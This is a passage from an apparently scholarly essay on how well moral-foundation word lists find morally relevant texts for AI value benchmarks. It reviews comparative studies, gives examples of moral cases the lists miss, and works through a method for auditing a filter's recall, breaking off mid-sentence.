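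The second formula did worse in the German test. Hardly any correlations were significant, either among the dictionaries or between the dictionaries and the people. This makes sense, because under the second formula every false match for authority also lowers the score for care. The formula also works poorly on short texts. A sentence with one listed word scores 1 for that word's foundation and 0 for the rest, and a sentence with no listed words has no score because the formula divides zero by zero.

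Some programs remove stop words, very common words such as "we" and "of", before they count the length of a text. This affects even the first formula, yet researchers seldom report whether their program did it. A typical stop-word list would cut the 20-word passage to eight words and raise its score for care from 10 to 25. Rehbein and colleagues point out that stop-word lists of different sizes can therefore lead to different results.

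### Tweets, comments, news and rules of thumb

Nguyen and colleagues used far more human labels. They pooled 87,135 short texts from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus and the news articles used to build the eMFD. They counted a text as containing a foundation if at least one annotator had said so. They trained a classifier, Mformer, on nine-tenths of the texts, then tested it, the three lexicons and DDR on the remaining tenth. DDR compares averaged word vectors instead of looking for exact matches.

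Their measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen text that contains loyalty a higher score than a randomly chosen text that does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

| Foundation | MFD | MFD 2.0 | eMFD | DDR | Mformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Care | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
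| Fairness | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Loyalty | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Sanctity | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

All three lexicons beat chance on every foundation, so they detect some of what human readers see, but not very much. For loyalty, the best of the three ranks the right text first six times in ten.

Mformer has an advantage here because it was trained on texts by the same people and labels by the same annotators as the test data. The eMFD has a smaller advantage, since its word weights come from highlights in the same news articles that supplied the test sentences. Many of the texts in the Twitter and Reddit corpora were selected using DDR, and the news articles had to contain at least one MFD word. When sampling has already removed most low-scoring texts, it is harder to distinguish the remaining texts by their scores. This may partly explain DDR's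 poor results, and the lexicons might do somewhat better on unfiltered text.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the methods on datasets that Mformer was not trained on. One was a set of 115 one-sentence vignettes. Psychologists wrote most of them to show a violation of exactly one moral foundation, such as a woman refusing to stand when the judge walks into the courtroom. Mformer reached an AUC of 0.95 on authority, compared with 0.69 for the MFD 2.0, so its advantage is not due only to familiar data.

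Another test used 29,239 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry 101, the collection that supplied ValueNet's scenarios. Of these tests, this one uses material closest to that of a value benchmark. Half of the rules have 11 tokens or fewer. The word counts often did only marginally better than chance, while Mformer's AUC ran from 0.70 to 0.80. The labels are noisy because a single worker labelled each rule. One worker, for example, labelled "It's fun to go swimming on a hot day" as being about authority and care. Such noise pulls every method's AUC towards 0.5, including Mformer's, so it doesn't explain why the lexicons did so much worse.

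### Fathers, mothers and wives

The lexicons also contain assumptions about people. The MFD 2.0 lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care. Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of this on their 6,800 posts about family disputes. With the MFD 2.0, the 1,472 posts that mention a father scored higher on authority and lower on care than the 2,180 that mention a mother. Mformer gave the two groups similar scores on every foundation, which suggests that the difference came from the list and not from what fathers and mothers did in the stories.

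The same list caused a larger distortion in an earlier study of r/AmITheAsshole. The researchers counted a post as containing a foundation if it had any MFD 2.0 word for that foundation, as a simple lexicon filter does. Under this rule, authority, care, loyalty and sanctity all featured heavily in posts about family and marriage, and only fairness played a small part. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with Mformer, only loyalty stood out.

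The words in the MFD 2.0 may explain this. Besides "father" and "mother", it lists "wife" under loyalty and "marry" under sanctity. If a man writes that his wife and his mother argued over seating at a wedding, his post counts as containing loyalty and care, whether or not the argument involved either. Mformer's figures are also an imperfect standard, because Nguyen and colleagues counted the top-scoring 20% of all posts as containing each foundation. This fixes the overall total in advance, so the figures show only which topics have more than their share. The relative pattern hardly changed when they used the top 30%.

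Collecting test items on authority with the MFD 2.0 would return many stories about fathers. Many of these would describe real moral problems, so human annotators might well keep them. The test would then measure how a model judges fathers as much as how it judges authority.

### Six instruments on 810 manifestos

*Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos* (Stecker and Hopp, 2025) tested whether six instruments for measuring moral foundations agree with one another. Large disagreements would show that at least one instrument is wrong, even if the correct scores are unknown. Hopp had led the team that built one of the six, the eMFD. The study used 810 manifestos from 324 parties in 29 countries, written in English, Spanish, German or Dutch. The main comparison used English translations so that every instrument scored the same words.

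Stecker and Hopp scored all 961,455 sentences with the MFD, the MFD 2.0, the eMFD, DDR and two newer methods, then averaged each instrument's scores for each manifesto. The first newer method, Contextualized Construct Representation (CCR), works like DDR but, instead of using seed words, compares whole sentences with items from a psychological questionnaire or short descriptions of moral violations. The second, MoralBERT, is a set of language models trained on social media posts that people had labelled for moral foundations.

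The instruments' scores barely correlated, except for those of the MFD and the MFD 2.0, which share part of their vocabulary. The eMFD correlated with neither, although it also works by looking up words. CCR correlated slightly with MoralBERT and the eMFD, and DDR was mostly uncorrelated with the other instruments.

DDR also hardly distinguished between the foundations. Its scores for different foundations correlated at 0.6 to 0.9, so a manifesto that scored high on care usually scored high on purity and authority too. Averaging over whole manifestos may explain part of this, because it smooths out the differences between sentences. But if scores for single posts are also this correlated, a builder who sets a separate DDR cut-off for each foundation, as the Reddit corpus's builders did, will pick many of the same posts for several foundations.

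Translation caused more disagreement. Stecker and Hopp scored each manifesto once in English with the original MFD and once in its own language with a published translation of the list. The correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from zero to just above 0.5. The German list did especially badly on authority and sanctity.

The instruments cannot all be measuring the same construct well, but the correlations do not show which of them, if any, measures it well. The study compared the instruments with human readers only once, on a category called "traditional morality" that the Manifesto Project's coders had assigned by hand. CCR came by far the closest to the coders' decisions.

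To see whether the disagreement would affect a real finding, Stecker and Hopp repeated a 2022 study by Bos and Minihold on party ideology and moral language. The ideological scale runs from green, alternative and libertarian parties to traditionalist, authoritarian and nationalist ones. Parties nearer the traditionalist end used less fairness language according to the MFD and the MFD 2.0, but appealed to fairness more according to CCR. The eMFD and DDR mostly showed no relation between ideology and moral language.

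The same word list could give different results in different languages. With translations of the MFD, traditionalist parties seemed to appeal to care more in Dutch- and German-speaking countries and less in English-speaking ones.

Stecker and Hopp did not repeat the original study exactly. They had expert ratings of ideology for only 92 of the manifestos, scored whole manifestos instead of sentences, and left out the original study's control for positive and negative tone. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about what traditionalist parties say. It is much better evidence that researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same manifestos by choosing a different instrument, since everything else in the comparison stayed the same.

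### The case for the lists

The lists seem to work better on news. The eMFD's developers tested it on 1,985 articles they had not used to build it. Its scores showed more loyalty and authority language in the right-wing outlet Breitbart and more care and fairness language in the left-leaning *Huffington Post*, as Moral Foundations Theory predicts. The MFD and the MFD 2.0 showed similar but less clear patterns. Correlations between eMFD and MFD 2.0 scores for the same foundation ranged from 0.16 for betrayal to 0.62 for harm. This agreement is modest, but stronger than Stecker and Hopp found between the same two lists on manifestos.

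Articles about killing scored higher on care in the eMFD, with a correlation of 0.36, and articles about legislation scored higher on fairness, at 0.33. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the topic labels came from a news database that assigns them partly by keyword, and a list of words about harm will naturally agree with a list of words about killing. The older lists did about as well on killing, at 0.37, and better on articles about people being wounded. The developers also used the scores to predict how often readers shared an article on Facebook. The eMFD explained 2.9% of the variation, an improvement on the older lists, which explained less than 1% each, but none of the lists predicts sharing well.

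No readers rated the moral content of these 1,985 articles, so the results show that the scores relate plausibly to other variables, but not that they match readers' judgments. Still, the sermon and news results together reasonably support a limited use of the word lists. When researchers average scores over many long texts and compare groups that differ a lot, they can use the lists to detect differences that theory predicts.

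### How well people agree

A defender of the lists could also argue that morality in text is subjective, so it is unfair to expect a dictionary to agree with people who disagree with each other. The best recent evidence on this comes from *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026), for which 66 annotators with research experience in human values marked values in 2,648 news articles and manifesto excerpts in nine languages. They used a refined version of Schwartz's theory that divides his ten values into 19.

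Even these experts disagreed a good deal. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.546 for the ten values and 0.486 for the 19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A common minimum is 0.667. For the ten values, agreement ranged from 0.367 among the German annotators to 0.696 among the Greek ones. These figures cover only passages that two annotators both marked, with at least half the words in common, so they leave out disagreements about whether a passage expressed a value at all. Senior experts then settled the differences.

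The final labels fit what is known about the parties. Conservative parties referred most to tradition, ecological parties to protecting nature, and nationalist and radical right-wing parties to power and conformity. So careful readers who often disagree about individual sentences can still produce sensible totals for a party.

The German manifesto study supports the same conclusion. The two students agreed on the exact span less than half the time, yet their totals for each text correlated at 0.79 or more. Disagreements between readers tend to average out over a long text. If subjectivity were the main reason for the dictionaries' poor results, averaging should have improved their totals too, but it mostly did not.

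Scharfbillig and colleagues criticise dictionaries for ignoring context, giving the ambiguous word "party" as an example. But they did not apply a dictionary to their own texts, so their results are not evidence for or against word lists for the Schwartz values. They also chose news articles that were "value-laden", because values are sparse in ordinary news and random sampling would have wasted the experts' time. The leaders of the language groups chose the articles from brief excerpts. This selection is also a filter, though it can include an article with no value words.

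### Using the scores as a filter

These studies tested lexicons as ways of scoring texts, and some of the errors they found matter little when a lexicon only selects texts. Rehbein and colleagues give the example of a conservative member of the German parliament who said that the Greens had called for "fair digital markets" a year earlier. Counting words wrongly attributes a concern for fairness to the speaker, but the sentence is still about fairness, so a filter can correctly keep it and a human annotator can work out whose view it is. The choice of scoring formula also doesn't affect an any-word filter, which only checks for at least one match.

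Disagreements between word lists about a word's category carry over in full to a benchmark that also uses its list to decide which value each item tests, as ValueNet probably did with its keywords. They matter less when annotators choose freely among all the categories.

Text length also matters. The evidence in favour of the lists comes from sermons and from news articles of at least 500 words, where hundreds of words could produce a match. In the 810 manifestos, most single sentences contained no word from the MFD or the MFD 2.0. Some of those sentences will have had no moral content, though Stecker and Hopp did not check how many. Even so, a filter that used either list on single-sentence texts would discard most of them unread.

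The AUC cannot settle how good a filter is, because filters with very different recall can have the same AUC. For a yes-or-no filter with recall $r$ that also keeps a share $q$ of the irrelevant texts, the AUC is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{r - q}{2}$$

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts are morally relevant. A short, strict list keeps 25% of the relevant posts and 5% of the others. Of the 700 posts it keeps, 250 are relevant, a precision of 36%. A long, loose list keeps 70% of the relevant posts and 50% of the others. Of the 5,200 posts it keeps, 700 are relevant, a precision of 13%. Both filters have an AUC of 0.60, about what the lexicons achieved for loyalty.

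For a benchmark with human annotators, the loose list may well be the better choice, even though the annotators would have more to read. Stecker and Hopp also think that missing relevant texts is the worse error at this stage.

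## The morally relevant cases a word list misses

A word list misses a case when the writer makes the moral stakes clear without using any word on the list. The invented scenarios below all avoid the keywords in the first section's table of moral foundations, although a list of several thousand words might catch one or two by chance. Researchers have published real examples of some of these misses. The rest are predictions based only on how people compile word lists.

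### Six kinds of missed case

Sometimes the writer reports an act and leaves the judging to the reader:

> Every Friday Marco got in before the other waiters, counted the tip jar and put two twenties in his coat.

Most readers will see from the early arrival and the coat that Marco is robbing his colleagues, even though the story doesn't use words a list may well contain, such as "steal", "cheat" and "unfair". The German manifestos contain documented cases close to this one. Rehbein and colleagues give three typical demands that their coders labelled as authority: preserving traditions, strictly punishing false statements in asylum procedures, and preventing illegal border crossings. Only the first matched the MFD or the MFD 2.0 under authority. However, the parties plainly approved of all three, and the coders marked only what a party presented as good or bad, so this evidence covers only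 writers who take a side in plain words. It is a fairly safe inference that lists also miss stories like Marco's, because a writer who takes no side has even less reason to use moral words.

Harm by omission gives a list less to match:

> Ivan got the recall notice for the car seat in March. In April he sold the seat to a couple on his street and didn't mention the notice.

Ivan did wrong by keeping quiet, and a writer can tell the whole story without a verb for keeping quiet. Words for omissions exist, such as "neglect" and "abandon", but a writer who uses one has already judged that the person should have acted. This suggests that word lists miss omissions more often than acts, but it is an inference, because neither the manifesto labels nor the Reddit labels separate the two.

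In technical, legal and office language, the people affected can disappear behind a procedure:

> From Monday, residents on the third floor will receive one overnight check instead of four, in line with the revised staffing model.

A relative of one of those residents would probably describe the change in words that a care list contains, but the manager who wrote the notice had good reason to avoid them. This problem has been documented in policy language. Two of the Left party's typical demands for equal treatment were "barrier-free accessibility" and vocational qualifications "regardless of age", and neither added to the fairness count of any dictionary that Rehbein and colleagues tried. These cases suggest that company memos, medical notes and contracts cause the same problem, but that is an inference.

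Slang and dialect often build a moral charge out of ordinary words:

> Jaz said she was skint so I bunged her fifty quid till payday. She was having me on, she'd just got back from Ibiza.

"Having me on" means deceiving me, but a program that looks up single words finds only "having", "me" and "on". List-makers also tend to start from the vocabulary of psychologists, who don't write like this. Misses in slang and dialect are inferred, but misses in other languages are documented. Translated lists agree only weakly with their originals, and lists of simple words miss German compounds. Adding more word forms doesn't solve the problem, since the German political dictionary had 18,652 entries and still did poorly on the manifestos.

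A list can also fail because the theory behind it has no category for the concern:

> Our landlord lets himself in on Tuesdays to have a look around. He always wipes his feet.

The tenant's complaint is about privacy, or about being free from interference in one's own home, and neither fits easily under care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. Rehbein and colleagues had to add a label for liberty, which some psychologists have proposed as a further foundation. It covers resentment of people who dominate others and restrict their freedom. In *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, Malik, Youk and colleagues build a lexicon on a rival theory, which treats moral rules as solutions to problems of cooperation. That theory has a separate category for respecting other people's property, which Moral Foundations Theory does not. How many cases a filter loses through such gaps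 will depend on the source, and it would presumably lose more from a forum for tenants than from one for soldiers.

Finally, the text may never present the harmed party as a victim:

> The new owners cleared the barn in one weekend, swallows' nests and all, and held the first wedding there in June.

Word lists for care contain many words for pain and injury, which people use about someone whose pain they have noticed. The lists may therefore miss harm to animals, future residents or workers in a distant factory, who often appear in a text only in the background, if at all. This is also an inference, but *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect support. It is a collection of German passages in which annotators marked moral arguments and the people in them. Even in these explicitly moral arguments, writers mentioned the people who would benefit from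 a demand 0.65 times per argument on average, and the people who would lose by it only 0.10 times.

### How often moral writing names a value

The manifesto study also gives the most direct estimate of how much moral writing uses no moral vocabulary. Its two student coders sorted the spans they highlighted into abstract values, such as "freedom", "injustice" or "the traditional family", and acts or goals, such as saving the planet or imposing draconian penalties for harmless offences. They labelled concrete policies, such as a particular tax, separately. Rehbein and colleagues report that roughly 20% of the moral spans named an abstract value, and that most of the others described acts or goals without strongly moral words.

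The counts for each student show that 20% is the upper end of the range:

| Topic | Student 1: spans | Naming a value | Student 2: spans | Naming a value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 354 | 33 (9%) | 419 | 99 (24%) |
| Media | 172 | 20 (12%) | 191 | 62 (32%) |
| Migration | 558 | 32 (6%) | 534 | 56 (10%) |
| All | 1,084 | 85 (8%) | 1,144 | 217 (19%) |

Leaving out the concrete policies raises the totals only to 9% and 21%. The students differed largely because of phrases like "protect freedom". The first marked the whole phrase as a goal, while the second marked just the word "freedom" and labelled it a value. Of the 144 overlapping spans that they labelled differently, 83 were of this kind.

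That example also shows why the figure doesn't measure a filter's recall. "Protect freedom" contains the word "freedom" whichever label it gets, so a filter with that word on its list would find it. A filter can also find a span by accident. No dictionary matched "preserving Germany's cultural identity" to loyalty, but the MFD lists "preserve" under purity, so a filter that reduces words to their dictionary forms and accepts any MFD word would still keep the sentence. Filters also usually select whole texts, so they need only one match in each.

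The last point matters most for short texts. Suppose that each moral span in a text has a chance $p$ of naming a value, independently of the others, and that the list contains every such name and nothing else. A text with $k$ moral spans then contains at least one match with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The students marked about 62 spans in an average manifesto text, so the chance of a match is above 99% whether $p$ is 0.08 or 0.19. They marked about one span for every 16 tokens, so a 12-token ValueNet scenario has room for roughly one. With a single span, the chance of a match is $p$, or between 8% and 19%. A longer post with five spans would have a chance between 34% and 65%.

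Real recall will differ from these numbers because acts and goals can contain listed words, which raises it, and real lists omit some names of values, which lowers it. Writers on Reddit may also name values more or less often than German parties do. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact figures, and the same list can catch nearly every manifesto while dropping most one-sentence scenarios.

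Migration accounted for about half of each student's moral spans in the table, but only 38% of the first student's named values and 26% of the second's. A filter that found only named values would therefore return too little about migration and too much about culture and the media, rather than a random sample of the cases. One likely reason is that parties have stock phrases for media values, such as "freedom of the press", while their moral claims about migration are mostly about what should happen to particular people.

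### Thin and implicit morality

The Reddit corpus has a "thin morality" label for moral judgments that a word list built on the moral foundations is likely to miss. Philosophers call words such as "wrong", "good" and "ought" thin because they judge an act without describing it, whereas thick words such as "cruel" and "loyal" do both. The label follows the same idea, and would apply to a comment such as "That's messed up, you don't do that to people".

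About 41% of the moral comments in the corpus carry this label, some alongside another label. A list of thick words would match little in many of these comments, even though readers easily recognized them as moral.

Some list-makers have tried to catch these cases by adding thin words such as "right", "wrong" and "good". In the German political dictionary, only 5,198 of the 18,652 entries belong to a foundation, and the other 72% are in a general moral class. A builder who uses only the foundation categories of such a dictionary discards most of its entries. But the general words also bring in irrelevant texts, such as directions to the station, mentions of wrong numbers and product reviews.

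A thin label describes the comment, not the event behind it. "That's messed up" could be a reply to a story about a stolen bicycle or about an insult to somebody's religion, and the theory has a category for each. A benchmark builder who wants situations may find no moral vocabulary in the comment, and none in the story either, because the storyteller left the judging to the commenters.

Trager and colleagues also had annotators mark whether moral sentiment was implicit or explicit. That label comes closer than any other to identifying the comments a word list would miss, and a builder could use it to compare a list's recall on implicit and explicit comments. But Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MFRC* lists six fields (text, subreddit, bucket, annotator, annotation and confidence), none specifically for this label, so a builder would first need to check whether the downloaded annotations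 include it. The corpus probably also understates the share of implicit comments on Reddit, because half the sample came from comments that scored high on similarity to moral seed words.

### What people's other words reveal

Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, collected 107,798 Facebook status updates from 2,691 people who had also filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a survey about people's moral concerns. They tried to predict each person's survey answers from that person's posts. Predictions based on all the words in the posts were more accurate than those based on the moral words alone.

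The words that a moral lexicon leaves out carry information about what people care about. Anyone who uses a lexicon to decide which writers or posts express a value therefore discards some of that information before the analysis begins.

The study supports the claim that moral concern shows up in ordinary vocabulary, but it is weaker evidence that word lists miss moral situations, because a word can predict a person's moral concerns even when the post raises no moral issue. A person who often mentions Sunday services is more likely to care about purity, but a post about the time of a service poses no moral question. Some of the extra accuracy probably comes from such clues to religion, age and way of life. The study doesn't show how many of the posts without moral words contained a usable moral case.

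### Matches without a moral argument

A word list also keeps texts it should exclude. The best data on this come from the Moralization Corpus, because Becker and colleagues retrieved passages with a dictionary and then had people check the results. They began with 130 German words, including words for freedom, fairness and guilt, and expanded the list to about 3,000 entries by adding words used in similar contexts. They included words that are moral only in context, such as "guise". They then collected five-sentence passages that contained at least one entry.

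Two annotators with a background in linguistics read each passage and decided whether it was a moralisation, which the project defines as a text that invokes a moral value to support a demand. An expert settled disagreements. Two passages about child poverty contain the same dictionary phrase, but only one is a moralisation. Its writer attacks a mayor who keeps silent about child poverty while promoting prestige projects, and says that politicians should answer for the waste. In the other passage, researchers collect data on child poverty and look for recurring themes.

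Of 11,503 passages, 21.2% were moralisations. The share varied a great deal by type of text:

| Type of text | Passages | Moralisations |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary debates | 1,583 | 36.1% |
| Commentaries | 1,807 | 33.6% |
| Interviews | 1,855 | 32.5% |
| Letters to the editor | 1,553 | 27.8% |
| Court reports | 1,337 | 12.1% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 1,659 | 7.3% |
| Non-fiction books | 1,709 | 5.5% |

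To find 100 moralisations with this dictionary, someone would have to read about 280 passages from parliamentary debates but about 1,800 from non-fiction books. A benchmark builder therefore can't assume that a precision figure from one source holds for another, even with the same word list.

The overall share of moralisations is probably too low by the project's own standard. In the test set, about a seventh of the data, three experts rechecked the passages that earlier annotators had labelled neutral and found 278 more moralisations. This raised the test set's share to 44.7%, compared with about 18% in the rest of the corpus, which nobody has rechecked. The share also depends on who does the labelling. When five people labelled the same 150 passages, the two student assistants called 23% to 24% of them moralisations, while the three more experienced researchers averaged 38%.

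The figure is also too low for a value benchmark because a moralisation needs a demand, explicit or implied, whereas a morally relevant situation doesn't. One passage from a history book describes some seventy million dead and the recklessness of the politicians who let the wars begin. Most of the human annotators labelled it neutral because it contains no demand, but a tester could easily use it to write a question about responsibility. The share of passages a benchmark could use must therefore be higher than the share of moralisations, though the corpus doesn't show by how much. The corpus also can't be used to measure the dictionary's recall, since every passage in it contains a dictionary word.

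Idioms are the most obviously harmful of a filter's common false matches. "With all due respect, the printer is out of toner" matches an authority keyword but has no moral content worth testing. Neutral mentions, like the study of child poverty, are usually just as useless and harder to remove automatically, because the keyword has its normal meaning.

Negation usually doesn't change a text's topic, and neither does quoting an opponent, so a filter is right to keep such texts. "She would never betray him" is still about loyalty. Becker and colleagues count a passage as a moralisation even when it argues that a moral act, such as making amends, is not required.

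Human labellers can remove the idioms and neutral mentions, so these false matches mainly add reading time. They do more harm when a builder takes a fixed number of texts per category, because each one then takes a place that a real case could have filled.

A builder could have a language model do the sorting, but the five models that Becker and colleagues tried on their task tended to go wrong where a word list does, on neutral uses of moral vocabulary and on moral points that the writer left unsaid. Each model was tested with seven versions of the instructions. On the 150 passages, the models called 59% moralisations, far more than any group of people did. Many of the 729 false alarms came from neutral passages with words such as "duty", "responsibility" or "wrong", including passages that only quoted them. In 51 of the 85 misses, a model overlooked a demand, and 43 of those demands were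 implicit. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may do better.

### The lexical hypothesis

A defender of word lists can answer much of this with the lexical hypothesis from personality psychology. It holds that speakers eventually have a word for any difference between people that matters in daily life, so researchers can find the differences by collecting the words. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert applied this principle to an English dictionary and found almost 18,000 words that describe people. Applied to values, the hypothesis holds that every important value has a word. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) relies on it to look for the values of AI models through the words that name them.

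A good reply to some of the complaints above is that the lists in use do badly because they are short or follow one theory too closely, and a builder can fix either problem by collecting more words. The landlord's visits fall outside the five foundations, but somebody who compiled a list from a dictionary instead of a theory would include "privacy" and "freedom". English also has words for thin judgments.

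The hypothesis is about a language, however, while a filter works on texts, so coverage can be tested in two ways. A tester can take a set of values and check that each has a word. English will probably pass, since it is hard to describe an important value without finding a word or short phrase for it. Or a tester can take passages that readers have judged to be moral and count how many contain a word for the value. The manifestos are a test of the second kind, and only 8% to 19% of the moral spans contained a word for a value, even though such words were available. For example, the Left party asked for "barrier-free accessibility", although German has a word for equality.

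The two results are compatible because people don't always name the things they have words for. English has the word "thirst", but a customer asking a waiter for a second jug of water rarely uses it. Writers are most likely to name a value when they are trying to persuade, or when readers might not see which value is at stake. In a story about a car seat or a tip jar, the facts make the value clear, so naming it would add little.

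The defender could reply by adding words for acts, such as "lie", "secret" and "promise", to the names of values. "Secret" would catch many broken confidences, though not the second story about Tom and Dana, which doesn't use the word. But more common words also match more ordinary text, and the 3,000 entries behind the Moralization Corpus already returned mostly passages that annotators called neutral. To be sure of catching Marco's case, the list would need a word like "tip", "jar" or "coat", and it would then return a great many ordinary posts about restaurants.

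The hypothesis better supports using value words as labels that a reader assigns after reading the text than searching for them. A reader can label the care home notice "care" even though the word isn't in it. Labeling requires only that the language have a word for the value, while searching also requires that the writer used it.

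## Measuring what a filter has thrown away

Suppose a filter keeps 4,000 texts, and annotators find that 2,400 of them are morally relevant. If the filter threw away another 100 relevant texts, its recall is 2,400 out of 2,500, or 96%. If it threw away 10,000, its recall is 19%. The kept texts are the same in both cases, so someone has to read some of the rejected texts to find out which figure is right. Adding annotators or improving the labels for the kept texts can't show this.

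Benchmark builders can easily overlook what a filter has thrown away, because even a filter with poor recall may return plenty of usable material. In *STAIRS Redux*, Blair (1996) uses the information scientist Don Swanson's phrase "fallacy of abundance" for the mistake of finding a satisfying amount on a subject and concluding that little remains hidden.

### How well people choose search words

Blair was looking back on *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), which followed two lawyers defending a contractor in a dispute over the building of San Francisco's BART rail system. The lawyers had just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, in an IBM search program called STAIRS. They made 51 requests for information, which two paralegals turned into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for more until they stated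 in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed they had over 75% of the relevant documents.

On the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%.

To find missed documents, the researchers altered the lawyers' own searches. If a search required four words, they looked at documents that contained only three of them, and at similar near misses. They gave random samples of these documents to the lawyers, who didn't know that their searches had missed them. Sampling the whole collection was impractical because fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to most requests. The count therefore left out any relevant documents beyond the near misses, so 20% is an upper limit.

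One request concerned an accident. People who wrote critically about it called it an "accident", while those who might have been to blame preferred "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". A search for "accident" therefore favoured one side's account. The same could happen in a value benchmark if the people who write "betrayed" are mostly the ones who feel betrayed. For another request, which began with three key terms, Blair and Maron later found 26 more words and phrases that retrieved further relevant documents.

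The 20% figure shouldn't be applied to moral lexicons. The paralegals often required several words at once, which lowers recall sharply, whereas a lexicon filter needs only one match. But the legal documents averaged about 10,000 characters, and word searches catch long texts more easily than short ones. The broader lesson is that people who knew the case thoroughly, and saw mostly relevant results, couldn't tell that they were missing four documents in five. A lawyer who ran five of the searches averaged 15.2% recall, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

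In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, King, Lam and Roberts (2017) asked 43 people, mostly political science students at a selective college, for keywords that would pick out tweets about Obamacare from 10,000 tweets containing "healthcare". The participants could look at a sample of the tweets. The median list had eight words. Together the lists contained 149 different words, 66% of which appeared on only one person's list. In a second task, on the Boston Marathon bombings, that share was 59%. No two people produced the same list.

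Different lists can still retrieve much the same texts if the words that only one person thinks of are rare. King and colleagues therefore measured the average sentiment of the tweets that each of the 43 Boston lists retrieved, and found that it ranged from very negative to positive. Moral lexicons should vary less, because they are much longer than eight words and their makers often expand them by computer, but the expansion still starts from words that somebody thought of. King and colleagues point out that people are bad at recalling relevant words but good at recognising them, so a builder who reads some rejected texts may spot words that never came to mind.

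### The recall audit

An audit starts with a definition of moral relevance that doesn't depend on the word list. Annotators who look for "expressions of loyalty" may end up looking for loyalty words. Under the coding guide for MFTCXplain, the multilingual benchmark by Trager and colleagues, annotators judge whether a text's author communicates a moral attitude, emotion, judgment or issue. This criterion mentions no particular words, but it covers only what authors communicate. It might exclude the story about Ivan, who sold a recalled car seat without mentioning the recall, because the narrator expresses no view of him. For a benchmark of situations, annotators could instead answer the question, "Does anyone here act, or have to decide how to act, in a way that a reader could reasonably call right or wrong?"

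Next, the builder draws a random sample from all the rejected texts. This is only possible if the builder kept those texts or can collect them again. The sample must not favour texts that look promising, because the calculation assumes that every rejected text had the same chance of selection.

The annotators should then label the rejected texts without knowing which ones the filter rejected. The easiest way is to shuffle them together with kept texts and hide any highlighted keywords. An annotator who knows that a text was rejected may expect to find nothing in it. The same people should label both groups, since a stricter standard for one group would distort the recall estimate. Blair and Maron also sent the lawyers some sets of documents more than once, weeks apart, and found their judgments almost perfectly consistent. An auditor can check consistency the same way by repeating a few dozen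 texts.

Now the builder can estimate recall. Let $N_0$ be the number of rejected texts, $n_0$ the number sampled, and $r_0$ the number of sampled texts that are relevant. If $R_1$ is the number of relevant texts among those kept, then

$$\hat{R}_0 = N_0 \times \frac{r_0}{n_0}, \qquad \text{recall} \approx \frac{R_1}{R_1 + \hat{R}_0}$$

For example, a source might have 100,000 texts, of which the filter keeps 4,000. Annotators label all 4,000 and find 2,400 relevant, so the filter's precision is 60%. They also label 1,000 of the 96,000 rejected texts and find 25 relevant, or 2.5%. At that rate, the filter missed about 96,000 × 0.025 = 2,400 relevant texts, so its recall is about 2,400 out of 4,800, or 50%.

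The sample contained 25 relevant texts out of 1,000, but a different sample might have contained 18 or 33. The 95% interval for the share of relevant texts is about 1.6% to 3.7%, which corresponds to roughly 1,550 to 3,550 missed texts and a recall of about 40% to 61%.

This shortcut works because the annotators labelled every kept text, so only the number of missed texts is uncertain. If they labelled just a sample of the kept texts, both numbers are uncertain. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, compared nine ways to calculate an interval in that case. The method he recommends uses simulation. For each group of texts, a program repeatedly draws a plausible number of relevant texts, given what the sample contained. It computes recall from each pair of numbers and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. (The draws come from a beta-binomial distribution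 with both starting parameters set to 0.5.)

Webber advises against the familiar "plus or minus" interval based on the normal curve. In simulations of large legal searches, these intervals should have contained the true recall 95% of the time but did so only 86% of the time. For one search system in a 2009 competition, the method gives an interval from 49% to 107%.

He also found that taking a fifth of the sample from the kept texts and four-fifths from the rejected ones gave close to the narrowest interval for recall in most of his cases, though it leaves precision less certain. Most benchmark builders already label every kept text, so they can draw the whole audit sample from the rejected ones.

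Finally, the auditor sorts the misses and a random sample of the relevant kept texts by kind, such as slang or harm by omission. If omissions make up 40% of the misses and 10% of the kept texts, the benchmark has too small a share of omissions as well as too few texts. The breakdown is rough with only 25 misses. If 10 of them are omissions, the 95% interval around that 40% runs from 21% to 61%. An auditor who wants more examples can search the rejected texts for them, as long as the recall estimate excludes them.

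### When relevant texts are rare

Suppose moral texts are ten times rarer in the source. The filter keeps 400 texts, of which 240 are relevant, and rejects 99,600, which contain another 240. Recall is still 50%, but a sample of 1,000 rejected texts will contain only two or three relevant ones on average. If the annotators find two, the estimated recall is 55%, with an interval from about 25% to 91%.

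About one sample in eleven will contain no relevant texts, and the formula will then give a recall of 100%. But finding none in a sample of 1,000 is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, the filter would have missed about 300 relevant texts, and recall would be about 45%.

The uncertainty depends mainly on how many relevant texts turn up in the sample, much more than on how many texts the annotators read. To expect 25 finds, as in the first example, they need to read about 25 divided by the share of rejected texts that are relevant:

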